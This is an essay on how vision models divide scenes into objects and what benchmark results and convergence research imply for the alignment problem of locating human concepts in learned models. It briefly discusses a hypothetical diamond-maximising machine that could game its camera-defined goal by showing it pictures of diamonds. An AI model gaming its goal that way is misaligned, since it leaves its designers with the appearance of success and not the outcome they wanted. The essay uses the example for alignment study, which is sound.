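The measure in step 4 is the average dot product of poke and motion. For *R* pokes **f**₁ to **f**_R at the same place, the score of point *u* is

*s*(*u*) = (1/*R*) Σᵣ **f**ᵣ · **d**ᵣ(*u*),

where **d**ᵣ(*u*) is the average motion of *u* across the outcomes sampled for poke *r*. The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which picks the cut that best separates high values from low ones.

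Suppose someone pokes the free mug in the example photograph, first to the right (1, 0) and then up (0, 1). The motions in this table are invented.

| Point | Motion after first poke | Motion after second poke | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle of the free mug | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.85 |
| Body of the held mug | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.05 |
| Table | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.00 |

The held mug moves in both outcomes, but its motion is unrelated to the poke, so its two products, 0.6 and −0.5, nearly cancel. SpelkeNet often produces such stray motion, which is one reason for using several pokes. The other reason is that a push can have more than one plausible result. Pulling a person's hand, for example, may move only the arm or the whole person. An earlier system, the Counterfactual World Model (CWM), made a single prediction, which blurred such outcomes together.

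SpelkeNet can also divide a whole scene. The researchers poke many places that the network rates as likely to move and list how each pixel moves in response to each poke. The dot products of every pair of lists form a Gram matrix, like those for patch embeddings, except that two points are similar when they move together. Two identical mugs therefore don't count as similar just because they look the same.

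### Scores and typical errors

In the main test, each method receives one point on an object and has to return the segment. The two measures are mean overlap (shared area divided by total area) and average recall, which is the share of segments whose overlap exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. For average recall, a segment with an overlap of 0.8 scores about 0.6 because it passes about three-fifths of the thresholds.

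*Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor called PSI, which can also generate an image of how the scene would look after a push. The table combines results from both papers.

| Method | Trained on | Average recall | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet and PSI | Video and optical flow | 0.541 | 0.681 |
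| SAM2 | Outlines | 0.482 | 0.623 |
| CWM | Video | 0.327 | 0.481 |
| DINO, Base | Still images | 0.271 | 0.499 |
| DINOv2, Large | Still images | 0.252 | 0.493 |
| DINOv2, Giant | Still images | 0.225 | 0.455 |
| ProMerge | Nothing new; uses DINO features | 0.342 | 0.431 |
| EISEN | Motion in video | 0.158 | 0.334 |

PSI and SpelkeNet have the same scores on this benchmark to three decimal places. The later PSI paper adds more comparisons and significance tests. EISEN, a forerunner from 2022, learned from moving objects which parts of a still image belong together. It worked on the simple scenes it was trained on, but not on more complex ones.

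Methods based on DINO tend to err by merging neighbouring objects of the same category, as the same-object probe did with identical cars in DINOv2's later layers. SAM2 instead tends to treat a patterned or textured area, such as a printed design, as a separate object even though it can't move by itself.

The DINO scores depend on a simple readout. The supplement to *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* says that the DINOv2 baseline compares the embedding at the chosen point with all the others, applies a threshold and tidies up the edges. Khalil Sabri and colleagues found that some of DINOv2's attention heads separate individual objects of the same kind much better than embedding similarity does, so a better readout might pick out movable things despite the low scores here.

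SAM2's result partly reflects how the researchers chose among its three masks. They used the one with the highest confidence score, which did better than a random choice (an overlap of 0.623 against 0.590). But under SAM's conventions, a click on a logo can mean just the logo, and SAM2 was given no indication that the benchmark required movable wholes. In their own tests, Mintun and colleagues allowed for this ambiguity by also scoring whichever of the three masks fitted best. SpelkeBench doesn't report that score for SAM2.

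A second test suggests what it might be. The methods must find every object in the image without being given a point, and the scoring pairs each true segment with the prediction that best matches it.

| Method | Precision | Average recall | Mean overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet and PSI | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| SAM2 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| ProMerge | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

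SAM2's overlap of 0.68 equals SpelkeNet's when SpelkeNet is shown where the object is. The outline of the movable thing is therefore usually among the many that SAM2 proposes, although picking the best of many would raise any model's score. SAM2's precision is low because it also proposes labels, textures and parts. It can find the boundaries of movable things but has no way to mark which of its proposals are movable things. SpelkeNet has a slightly higher F1 than ProMerge, but the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.082), and SpelkeNet's precision is significantly lower.

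SpelkeNet's advantage in the main test also requires extra computation. With one poke and one sampled outcome, PSI's overlap was 0.587, below SAM2's. Eight pokes raised it to 0.679.

Better evidence for the physical notion comes from 3DEditBench, a task whose answer doesn't depend on what an annotator chose to outline. It has 100 real scenes in which an object is moved or turned, each with a picture of the true result. An editing program receives a mask of the object and has to produce that result. The average overlap between the edited object and the real one was 0.776 with PSI's masks and 0.633 with SAM's. SAM's masks often covered only part of the object, so the program moved that part and left the rest behind. One measure of image quality showed no significant difference between the two.

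### Pushes with more than one answer

Defining objects as things that move together also leaves some ambiguity between part and whole. Pushing the lid of an open laptop turns only the lid, while pushing the base moves the whole laptop. The segment therefore depends on where and how somebody pushes, much as SAM's answer depends on which of three masks a user picks. PSI can find parts like the lid from a suitable poke. On a benchmark of jointed objects, its mean overlap was 0.41, against 0.29 for the next best method.

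Defining objects as things that move together is harder when one thing rests on another. *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, NeuroAI Lab's project page for SpelkeNet, includes an example of a saucer in a stack. When the researchers poke the saucer, the segment includes everything it supports. The lab presents this as a sign that the network has learned about support, which seems right, but it creates a problem for the definition. Pushing a saucer moves the cup on it, while lifting the cup leaves the saucer where it is. Whether the two move together therefore depends on which one is moved, but whether two patches lie on the same object shouldn't depend on which patch you start from.

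Spelke's rigidity principle suggests a repair, which is to count two things as one object only if pushing either always moves the other. The 2026 paper has the means to test this, because PSI estimates, for every pair of objects, the probability that each moves if the other does. Venkatesh and colleagues use these probabilities to decide which object can be removed from a pile without disturbing the rest, but not to correct the segments.

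### Objects behind a screen

A Spelke object also continues to exist when nobody can see it. SpelkeNet and PSI provide little evidence about whether models represent hidden objects, since PSI, for example, was trained on pairs of frames at most a second apart. SAM 3's tracker stores an object's appearance from frames in which it was clearly visible. This can help it recognise a mug that comes out from behind a box, but the tracker could do this without representing the mug while it was hidden.

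Researchers have tested object permanence more directly in V-JEPA, a video model from Meta that learns by predicting the internal representation of hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels. Like the experiments with infants, the test uses two versions of a film, one possible and one impossible. In the impossible version, an object might go behind a screen and be gone when the screen is removed. The researchers measure how far the model's prediction for the next frames is from its representation of the actual frames, and count the model as correct if this error is larger for the impossible version. Guessing would be right half the time.

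*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested V-JEPA on three collections of films about intuitive physics. Its accuracy for object permanence averaged 85.7 per cent on IntPhys, 70.7 on GRASP and 72.1 on InfLevel. On IntPhys, V-JEPA did significantly better than untrained networks, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result. V-JEPA did less well with collisions and with films in which an earlier event determines what is possible later.

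Both V-JEPA and people did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen. This shared pattern of errors is weak evidence that V-JEPA represents objects as people do, because hiding the event gives any observer less information.

The permanence results also provide little evidence about whether the model tracks individual objects. According to the same paper, V-JEPA does best on properties that concern the content of a scene. If a mug vanishes, the content changes, and a network could register this by keeping track of the fact that there was a mug. If somebody swapped two identical mugs behind the screen, the content would stay the same and a film of the swap would look ordinary. Only a system that followed each mug along its path could represent the difference.

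Video models do worse on harder films. *IntPhys 2* (2025), by Florian Bordes and colleagues, used more complex artificial scenes. People were right almost every time, while the video models tested, including V-JEPA's larger successor V-JEPA 2, did little better than guessing. The models' success on the earlier films may thus depend on the simplicity of those films. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, suggests that more video may not be enough. Infants, after all, can soon reach for things and pull on them, which a network that only watches can't do.

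### Whether still photographs are enough

Photographs contain indirect evidence of which things move together, even though a network trained on them never sees motion. People carry mugs around, so the same sort of mug appears on many tables, in many hands and at many angles. The parts of a mug stay together from one picture to the next while its surroundings change. A network that has to predict hidden patches could therefore learn which parts go together from which combinations stay the same across pictures and which vary.

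The statistics of photographs are imperfect evidence of what moves. They could favour a logo as a unit because it varies from mug to mug, although nobody can detach it. A kitchen sink keeps its shape in front of many different walls, but it doesn't move. A rider and a horse appear both together and apart, which would help a network separate them, but a snail and its shell would look like a single thing to any learner, as they do to us.

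The SpelkeBench scores don't settle the matter. DINO, which trained on photographs, had about the same mean overlap as CWM, which trained on video (0.499 and 0.481), although CWM recovered more of the segments. Watching video is evidently not enough by itself. Explicit information about motion seems to help more. A version of PSI that trained without optical flow reached an overlap of 0.576, compared with 0.681 for the full model. (The table for this experiment gives CWM the scores that the main results give EISEN, apparently by mistake, so the comparison with CWM here uses the main results.)

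A fairer test would give the still-image models a trained readout too. Researchers could take pairs of patches from single frames of real videos, label each pair by whether the patches later move together, and train a probe on DINOv3's embeddings to predict the label. The most important pairs would be those where appearance misleads, such as a logo and the mug under it, or two touching books of the same colour. If the probe did well on these, it would suggest that a model trained only on photographs can capture much of what makes something a physical object. But the probe would have learned from motion labels, so the network could contain this information without using it to group patches.

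SpelkeNet needs motion only for training and can work from a single photograph at test time. An adult can likewise tell from a picture that a mug would move separately from the table.

### When motion and kind disagree

People don't always go by motion, so the physical notion of an object isn't simply the human one, and outlines aren't mere convention. When people follow something over time, though, they usually rely on motion more than appearance. They can track a thing in the sky without knowing whether it is a bird or a plane. In the "tunnel effect", a shape passes behind a screen and a shape of another colour comes out at the right moment, and adults tend to see one thing that has changed colour.

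When people count or name what is in front of them, they often divide it by kind of thing rather than by what moves together. They count a horse and its rider as two objects, and few would call the hand and the mug it holds in the example photograph a single object. A shirt moves with the person wearing it, but someone who clicks on it may mean only the shirt. The physical notion of an object can be partly defended, because it depends on how things would move under many different pushes, and the hand could let go of the mug. This defence also works for the horse and rider, but not for the logo on the mug, which people readily point out and name although no ordinary push would separate the two.

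Direct comparisons are scarce. The SpelkeBench papers compare models with outlines that researchers selected, and don't report how much ordinary people agree on what would move. The two-dot method of Adeli and colleagues could fill this gap if half of the participants judged whether two dots lie on the same object, and the other half judged whether pushing one dot would move the other. The two groups' answers should match for a mug and its handle, but might well differ for a logo, a shirt or a cup on a saucer. Where they differ, a model's answers could match one group's more closely than the other's.

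## What a match on objects would show about finding human concepts

An engineer who wants a robot to keep somebody's mug from breaking has to find what in the robot's learned model corresponds to the mug, because nobody wrote a "mug" entry for that goal to refer to. This is the ontology identification problem. If vision models divide scenes into objects as people do, that is some reason to expect the learned model to contain something that corresponds to the mug. The strength of that reason depends on why the match arises.

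### A machine told to make diamonds

*Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, gives the standard example of a machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Even with a seemingly easy definition of diamond, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, the programmers could fail in two ways. They may be wrong about what the world is ultimately made of, so that atoms are not basic in a better theory. Or they may know exactly what diamond is, but not how to find it in the machine's model of the world.

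Suppose the machine learns by considering every program up to a certain length and running time, and favouring those that best predict the signal from its camera. The programmers can interpret the predictions, because they know the camera's format. But the best program might work in any way at all, and there is no general rule for working out an amount of diamond from its inner workings. Defining the goal by the camera's signal doesn't help, because the machine could then succeed by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

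The programmers could instead make the machine describe every possible world as a collection of atoms, with each carbon atom labeled 6, and count the 6s bonded to four other 6s. This goes wrong when the machine gets evidence for nuclear and quantum physics. It can't represent a world where atoms aren't fundamental, so its simplest explanation is that a huge computer, itself built of atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation, and the carbon around us wouldn't count toward its goal. According to Arbital, similar trouble is likely long before any new physics, because a learning system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without discovering anything new about what they are.

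A goal that refers to a discarded ontology must be translated into the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the earliest worked attempt. Let *U* assign a value to each state in the old ontology, and let φ map each state in the new ontology to probabilities over the old states. Applying φ and then *U* gives a value to every new state. De Blanc looks for a φ, and a second map in the other direction, that let each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible when predicting the effects of actions and the readings of sensors.

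His test case is a machine in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten computer searches matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, which is what most people would want.

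The example favors the method because the goal concerns a square that the sensors can pick out. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given full value to the new second square and half value to the middle one, and a programmer might not agree with that. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also requires an explicit list of states for each ontology, which a trained network doesn't come with.

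A commenter on Arbital's page argues that the problem arises only from the diamond example, because nobody would define a goal by hand in terms of one physical theory. The commenter adds that a system that had learned what "programmer" or "diamond" refers to would probably adjust its beliefs about those things as its physics improved. This is a good reply to the worry about quantum physics, but it helps less with the robot, because the engineer still needs to know whether the system learned the right concept.

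### The argument for expecting a counterpart

The case for optimism has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Objects are part of the structure of the world. The parts of a mug stay together whoever is looking.
2. Systems that learn to predict the same world converge on its structure. People are such systems, and so are capable vision models.
3. A capable model therefore contains an internal counterpart of the human concept of an object.

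The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the general form of this view the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many different learning systems would arrive at roughly the high-level concepts that people use. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point to some everyday evidence for it. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise, and engineers can often merge networks or graft part of one onto another.

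This evidence fits the hypothesis, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. Babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them words, and the networks learned from text and pictures that people made. Either fact could produce shared concepts even if nothing about the world made some concepts more likely than others.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell also state the argument mathematically. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that neither observes directly. Alice's latent is *A* and Bob's is *B*. Their models may be quite different, so Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that *A* is a function of *B*, meaning that anybody who knew the value of *B* could work out *A*.

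The answer depends on two conditions, here written for *A*.

- Mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *A*) *P*(*X*₂ | *A*). For someone who knows *A*, the first observation carries no further information about the second.
- Redundancy: *H*(*A* | *X*₁) = 0 and *H*(*A* | *X*₂) = 0. Either observation alone is enough to determine *A*.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the state of one chunk from the exact state of a distant one.

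The translation theorem assumes that both *A* and *B* satisfy mediation. *A* is then guaranteed to be a function of *B*, whatever latent Bob chooses, if and only if *A* also satisfies redundancy. The "if" part holds because *B* must contain all the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. By redundancy, Alice can read *A* from either observation, so *A* is part of that shared information and *B* determines it. The "only if" part holds because Bob may choose *X*₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates. *A* must therefore be a function of *X*₁, and by the same reasoning of *X*₂.

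The theorem also tolerates errors. If *B* leaves ε bits of the shared information unexplained, and each observation leaves up to δ bits of uncertainty about *A*, then

*H*(*A* | *B*) ≤ ε + 2δ.

### The conditions on a mug

The mug in the photograph can illustrate what the theorem would need, using hypothetical numbers. Suppose the mug is equally likely to be red or blue, and that *X*₁ is a patch on its body and *X*₂ a patch on its rim. Each patch shows the colour and some random specks in the glaze. The colour is then an exact natural latent, because either patch reveals it and the specks in one patch are unrelated to those in the other. If someone else predicts the two patches as well as Alice does, using a latent that mediates between them, that latent determines the mug's colour.

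Now suppose a finger hides each patch a fifth of the time, independently of the other. A hidden patch leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour, so δ is 0.2, and Bob's latent could leave up to 0.4 bits of uncertainty. If the patches were hidden half the time, the limit would be 1 bit, the full initial uncertainty, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

Real fingers tend to cover neighbouring patches together, which causes a different problem. If a hand hides both patches a fifth of the time, you can tell from one patch whether the other is hidden, even if you already know the colour. The patches share 0.72 bits that the colour doesn't explain, so mediation fails. Alice can restore it by adding the hand's position to her latent, but the latent then describes a mug and a hand rather than one object.

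Redundancy is harder to satisfy when an object has distinct parts. Suppose that every mug has a handle whose colour is unrelated to the colour of its body. Patches on the body share one colour and patches on the handle share another, so the conditions pick out two units where people see one mug. Motion would join the two units, because if the mug slides to the left, one can tell from either part how far it went. A natural latent for the whole mug is therefore easier to find in video than in a photograph, as one would expect from Spelke's account of objects.

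Matching sets cause the opposite error. If people buy mugs in identical pairs, the colour of the right mug can be inferred from a patch on the left one, and the colour is a natural latent of the pair. Nothing in the two conditions requires a natural latent to belong to an individual object rather than a kind.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide their observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂. Choosing two patches on the same mug relies on the boundary that the theorem was supposed to explain. A fairer procedure would start with every patch in the image and search for sets of patches that have a natural latent, but it would find pairs of matching mugs as well as single mugs.

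More important for ontology identification, "*A* is a function of *B*" is a weak guarantee. The proof shows that Bob's latent may be the raw patch itself, so a model that only stored the pixels would satisfy the theorem without having anything an engineer could call a concept of the mug. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect more. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system with limited capacity should tend to represent it. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, and it fits some parts of a vision transformer better than others. In the Base size, a patch embedding has 768 numbers, exactly as many as the patch has pixel values, so it doesn't have to compress the patch. The summary token does have to compress the whole image into 768 numbers, but it holds less information than the patches do about which features go together.

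### Whose boundaries are they?

One objection to Premise 1 is that object boundaries reflect what people care about and what their bodies can do. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, trace this idea to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or Umwelt. A tick's world consists of differences in temperature, and a bat's consists of echoes. The psychologist James Gibson added that perception depends on what an animal can do in its surroundings. On this view, people see a mug as a unit because they have hands that can grasp it.

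The physical test for a Spelke object answers part of the objection, because a mug's rim would move with its handle even if people had no use for mugs. But the result depends on which forces we choose to consider. A kitchen sink stays in place when someone washes dishes in it, but a plumber can remove it. Premise 1 is therefore safest for systems that act at about the human scale. A household robot has to deal with the same forces as its owner, while a system that designs computer chips might have little use for mug-sized objects.

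### Whether learners converge

The best-known version of premise 2 is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. They proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training task, data and kind of input. As evidence, they reported that the more capable a language model is, the more closely the similarities between things in its representations match those in vision models.

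Their measure works on a collection of images with captions. For each image, the vision model supplies the *k* most similar images, and for its caption, the language model supplies the *k* most similar captions. The score is the share of these neighbours that match:

*s*ᵢ = |*N*ₐ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵦ(*i*)| / *k*.

If *k* is 10 and two of the ten captions belong to two of the ten images, the score is 0.2. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs.

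Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with far larger collections. With 1,024 pairs, DINOv2 and a language model called OpenLlama scored 0.135, well above the chance level of 0.01. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other picture of a cup because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can find a cup in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same brand. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

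When Koepke and colleagues kept *k* at 1 per cent of the collection's size as the collection grew, agreement between images and text stayed steady. The two kinds of model thus agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions raised agreement on the full ordering of similarities, but only to 51 to 58 per cent of the level that vision models reach with one another. Agreement also stopped rising with capability among recent language models when the researchers ranked them by reasoning tests.

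Other critics question the measures themselves. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some standard scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider layers inflate the score, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times, recorded a score τ that unrelated pairs would rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score *s* to

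max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used global measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection, so the "local" agreement that remains is the same coarse agreement about categories.

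The dispute is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global relations, but weakens substantially as the measure becomes stricter about distances. By contrast, *Representing Beauty* (2025) cites work that translated between the embedding spaces of different networks without paired examples, which would be hard if the spaces had little structure in common. Koepke and colleagues attribute such results to restricted settings.

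Shared design may explain some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained ones were. A high similarity score therefore doesn't by itself show that models have discovered something about the world, though what trained networks share could still differ from what untrained ones share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests the more modest reading that models converge on the structure that generates their observations. That reading would be enough for the engineer with the robot, as long as the robot and its owner observe much the same things.

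Almost none of this evidence is about objects. The comparisons by Gröger and colleagues use the summary token, one vector for a whole image. Two networks could match in which photographs they represent as similar, yet differ in whether they represent a photograph as containing one mug or two. The closest evidence comes from comparing patch embeddings across vision models, which differ a good deal depending on the training task. A defender of premise 2 can answer that some of the differences come from the readout, and that the premise concerns very capable models, which have learned nearly all they can from their data. The training of DINOv3 counts against the second answer, because the similarities between its patches became noisier even as it got better at classifying photographs, so greater capability did not by itself bring a cleaner division into objects.

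### Photographs that people took

Models could also match people because of how photographers chose and framed the training images, rather than because of the structure of the world itself. To test this, researchers have trained models on video from head-mounted cameras worn by young children, in which objects are often blurred, cut off or half hidden.

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 30 months. Across nine tests of recognition and segmentation, the best networks averaged about 70 per cent of the score of the same kind of network trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on video from two other children did almost as well, and an untrained network reached 19 per cent.

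The children's networks were, however, less centred on objects. Their attention maps spread into the background, and they had more difficulty recognising a familiar object in front of a new background. This may not support the objection, because networks trained on a small sample of ImageNet had the same weakness, even though people had framed every picture. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network needs to see things against many different backgrounds before it can separate them from the background. A child's home has few backgrounds, so variety may matter more than framing.

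The attention maps in that study come from the summary token, so they may not reliably show how the model groups parts of an image. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a Large-size DINOv3 on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, then grouped patches similar to a chosen one and compared the groups with the outlines of movable things in SpelkeBench. The table gives the mean overlap.

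| Model | Training images | Input of 256 pixels | Input of 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, Large | Standard collection | 0.484 | 0.568 |
| DINOv3, Large | Children's video | 0.484 | 0.519 |
| V-JEPA 2, Large | Standard collection | 0.252 | 0.305 |
| V-JEPA 2, Large | Children's video | 0.373 | 0.383 |
| SAM2 | Outlines drawn or checked by people | 0.622 | Not reported |

With small images, the two versions of DINOv3 did equally well. With large ones, the standard version led by 0.049, but its training data was also far more varied, so we can't attribute all of that lead to framing. V-JEPA 2 even did better after training on the children's video. Aw and colleagues chose the best layer and threshold for each model on the benchmark itself, which somewhat inflates all the DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 scores. Even so, photographers' framing seems unlikely to be the main source of DINOv3's grouping,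 since a network trained without it groups nearly as well.

Aw and colleagues also built a model that, like SpelkeNet, finds segments by simulating a push. Its larger version scored 0.610 after training on about 7,000 hours of varied video and 0.500 after training on the children's video. The varied collection was about eight times as long, so this comparison again doesn't separate the effects of the amount of data, its variety and its framing.

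Head-camera video has no photographer, but it is still shot from a human point of view. A toddler turns towards interesting things, picks them up and holds them close to the face, and Orhan and Lake point out that the child has therefore partly structured the video before any network is trained on it. The rooms are also full of things that people made to be picked up. Video from a camera that nobody aims, in a place with few man-made things, would be a harder test, but it might be unfair because there would be fewer loose objects to find.

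The results are more informative about bodies than about named kinds. The model by Aw and colleagues doesn't address how children acquire concepts that go with words, and SpelkeBench doesn't test whether a model can tell what an object is. An earlier network learned some links between words and objects from 61 hours of one child's recordings, but *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes open questions about how robust and general that learning is. Video seems to help. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that video models learned more accurate and more robust representations of objects than image models trained on the same child's recordings.

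### Whether a network has an ontology at all

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Talk of a model's ontology suggests that one part of the network, *O*, describes the input *x* in terms of objects, and another part, *R*, reasons about that description, so that the network computes *R*(*O*(*x*)). Some alignment researchers doubt that trained networks work like this. A network might filter and combine information at every layer without ever producing a complete description. Or one might be able to divide the network in two at many different points, each giving a different list of things.

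DINOv2 somewhat supports the second possibility, since it grouped the red cars by surface, by individual and by kind at different depths. Asking which of these groupings is the model's ontology is therefore probably a mistake. Matching human behaviour doesn't settle whether a model has human concepts either. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks agreed in function although their internal representations didn't line up. A model could thus predict which dots people place on one object without containing anything that corresponds to the object as people conceive of it.

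The engineer can tolerate much of this. To protect the mug, the robot needs an internal representation that tracks this mug and that it uses when it acts. That representation can be spread over several layers or exist only in the relations between patches. Some attention heads in vision transformers seem to provide part of such a representation. When one head was redirected from one person to another, later heads still favoured the first person, so anyone who found only that head might wrongly conclude that they had found the model's whole representation of the person.

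Capable vision models probably contain information that researchers could match to a human concept of an object, but there may be several candidates, and none of them necessarily behaves like the human concept in every case.

### Why objects are an easy case

Objects have advantages that few other human concepts share. Any visible patch of a mug gives some evidence about the mug, and seeing it move briefly gives more. Infants divide scenes into objects before they know any words, so the division depends little on culture, and adults largely agree about clear examples. When people disagree about a case, they can push the thing and see what moves together.

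Consent has almost none of these advantages. Films of two operations could look the same even though one patient agreed to the operation and the other did not, because a relative signed the form. No frame would show which patient agreed, so the theorem's redundancy condition fails completely and there is no guarantee that another reasoner's latent will contain the answer. Adding records and conversations to the observations would help, since the form, the patient's own words and a later complaint all bear on whether the patient agreed. But people would still dispute how much the patient had to understand, or how much pressure from a doctor is too much, and better prediction would not settle either question.

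Arbital makes a similar point with carbon-14. A machine that learns about neutrons discovers that some carbon atoms are heavier than others, and its old goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of the heavy ones counts. People face the same sort of question about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities but not others. A better model of the brain adds detail about chimpanzees but doesn't settle whether "person" should include them. Deciding where a category ends can thus be a moral decision. This difficulty comes up constantly with harm, because calling an outcome harmful means comparing it with what would or should have happened otherwise.

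*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a different reason for pessimism: human values are complex and mostly implicit, so nobody can write them down as a mathematical function. But people also can't state the rule by which they see a mug as one thing, and networks have learned a fair approximation of that rule from examples. The more serious difference between values and objects is what the examples can teach. Representing what people call consent helps a network predict human writing, so training on that writing favors learning how people use the word. If people in the training data often say that somebody consented when the person was only silent, the network will learn that too. Lifting a mug can reveal an annotator's mistake about it, but no comparable test exposes a community's mistake about consent.

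Critics of the Platonic hypothesis give another reason not to generalise from objects. If image models and text models agree on broad categories but differ on details, a rough counterpart of "harm" may be easy to find, because stabbings and poisonings are very different from most other events. But people often need a machine to get harm or consent right in borderline cases. Such cases rarely matter for an object like a mug, because few decisions depend on exactly where its rim ends.

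Failure would be more informative than success. Two mugs are physically separate objects, and a model has plenty of redundant evidence of this to learn from. If capable models still could not represent them as two objects, there would be little reason to expect a usable counterpart of a concept like consent. Success would show only that a model can learn a concept when physical facts determine most of its boundary.

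## What it takes to show that a human concept has been located

An engineer who reports finding the concept of a mug in a robot's vision model could be making any of several claims. The weakest is that the embeddings contain enough information to identify which patches show the mug. The strongest is that some part of the model represents the mug, guides what the robot does, and still matches the human concept in kitchens unlike any in the training data. The table lists four claims from weakest to strongest.

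| Claim | What it means for the held mug | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | A probe can work out from the embeddings which patches belong to the mug | Accuracy on new images, compared with what the probe could learn by itself and with rival concepts |
| The model represents it as a unit | An identifiable item in the model stands for this mug and little else | The item responds to any visible part of the mug, but not to the other mug or to an empty table |
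| The model uses it | Later computation depends on the item | Removing or editing the item changes behaviour as the concept predicts, and equally large changes elsewhere don't |
| The item stays true to the concept | It still picks out what people mean by an object in unfamiliar cases | Tests on new kinds of scene in which rival concepts give different answers |

Each claim can hold without the next. The pixels of a photograph satisfy the first claim if the probe is powerful enough, since people also start from light alone. A model could have an item for the held mug but not use it to plan the robot's movements. It could also rely on an item that tracks "anything with a handle near a hand", which fits the mug in every training photograph but also fits a saucepan. The engineer needs the fourth claim, but most experiments on objects in vision models address the first.

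### Rival concepts that agree on most images

Suppose researchers label 100 pairs of patches by three concepts: whether the patches show the same individual, whether they show the same kind of thing, and whether they move together over the next second of film. The three labels match for 95 pairs, such as two patches on one mug, or one on a mug and one on a distant wall, but differ for the other five.

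| Pair of patches | Same individual | Same kind | Moves together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles of the held mug and the free mug | No | Yes | No |
| Rim of the held mug and body of the free mug | No | Yes | No |
| Finger and the mug it lifts | No | No | Yes |
| Held mug and the spoon standing in it | No | No | Yes |
| Lid and keyboard of a laptop that somebody is closing | Yes | Yes | No |

The researchers train a probe on "same individual" labels, and it classifies 95 of the 100 pairs correctly. That score is consistent with all three concepts if the probe also makes a few mistakes on the ordinary pairs.

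| Concept the probe really follows | Right on the 95 ordinary pairs | Right on the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same individual | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Same kind | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Moves together | 93 | 2 | 95 |

The probes that follow the wrong concept even do better on ordinary pairs, so the researchers have to look at the five answers separately. If these are yes, yes, no, no and yes, all five match "same kind" but only three match "same individual". A probe that errs at random on 5 per cent of pairs is (0.95/0.05)², or 361, times as likely to give this pattern if it follows kind as if it follows individuals.

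That figure is too optimistic, because a probe will probably slip more often on odd pairs than on ordinary ones. With a slip rate of 30 per cent, the ratio falls to (0.7/0.3)², or about 5. Both pairs that separate the two concepts also come from the same two mugs, so they aren't independent. Twenty pairs of matching objects from twenty photographs would be much better evidence. If the probe's output was "yes" for 14 of them, the ratio would be about 880 even at a 30 per cent slip rate.

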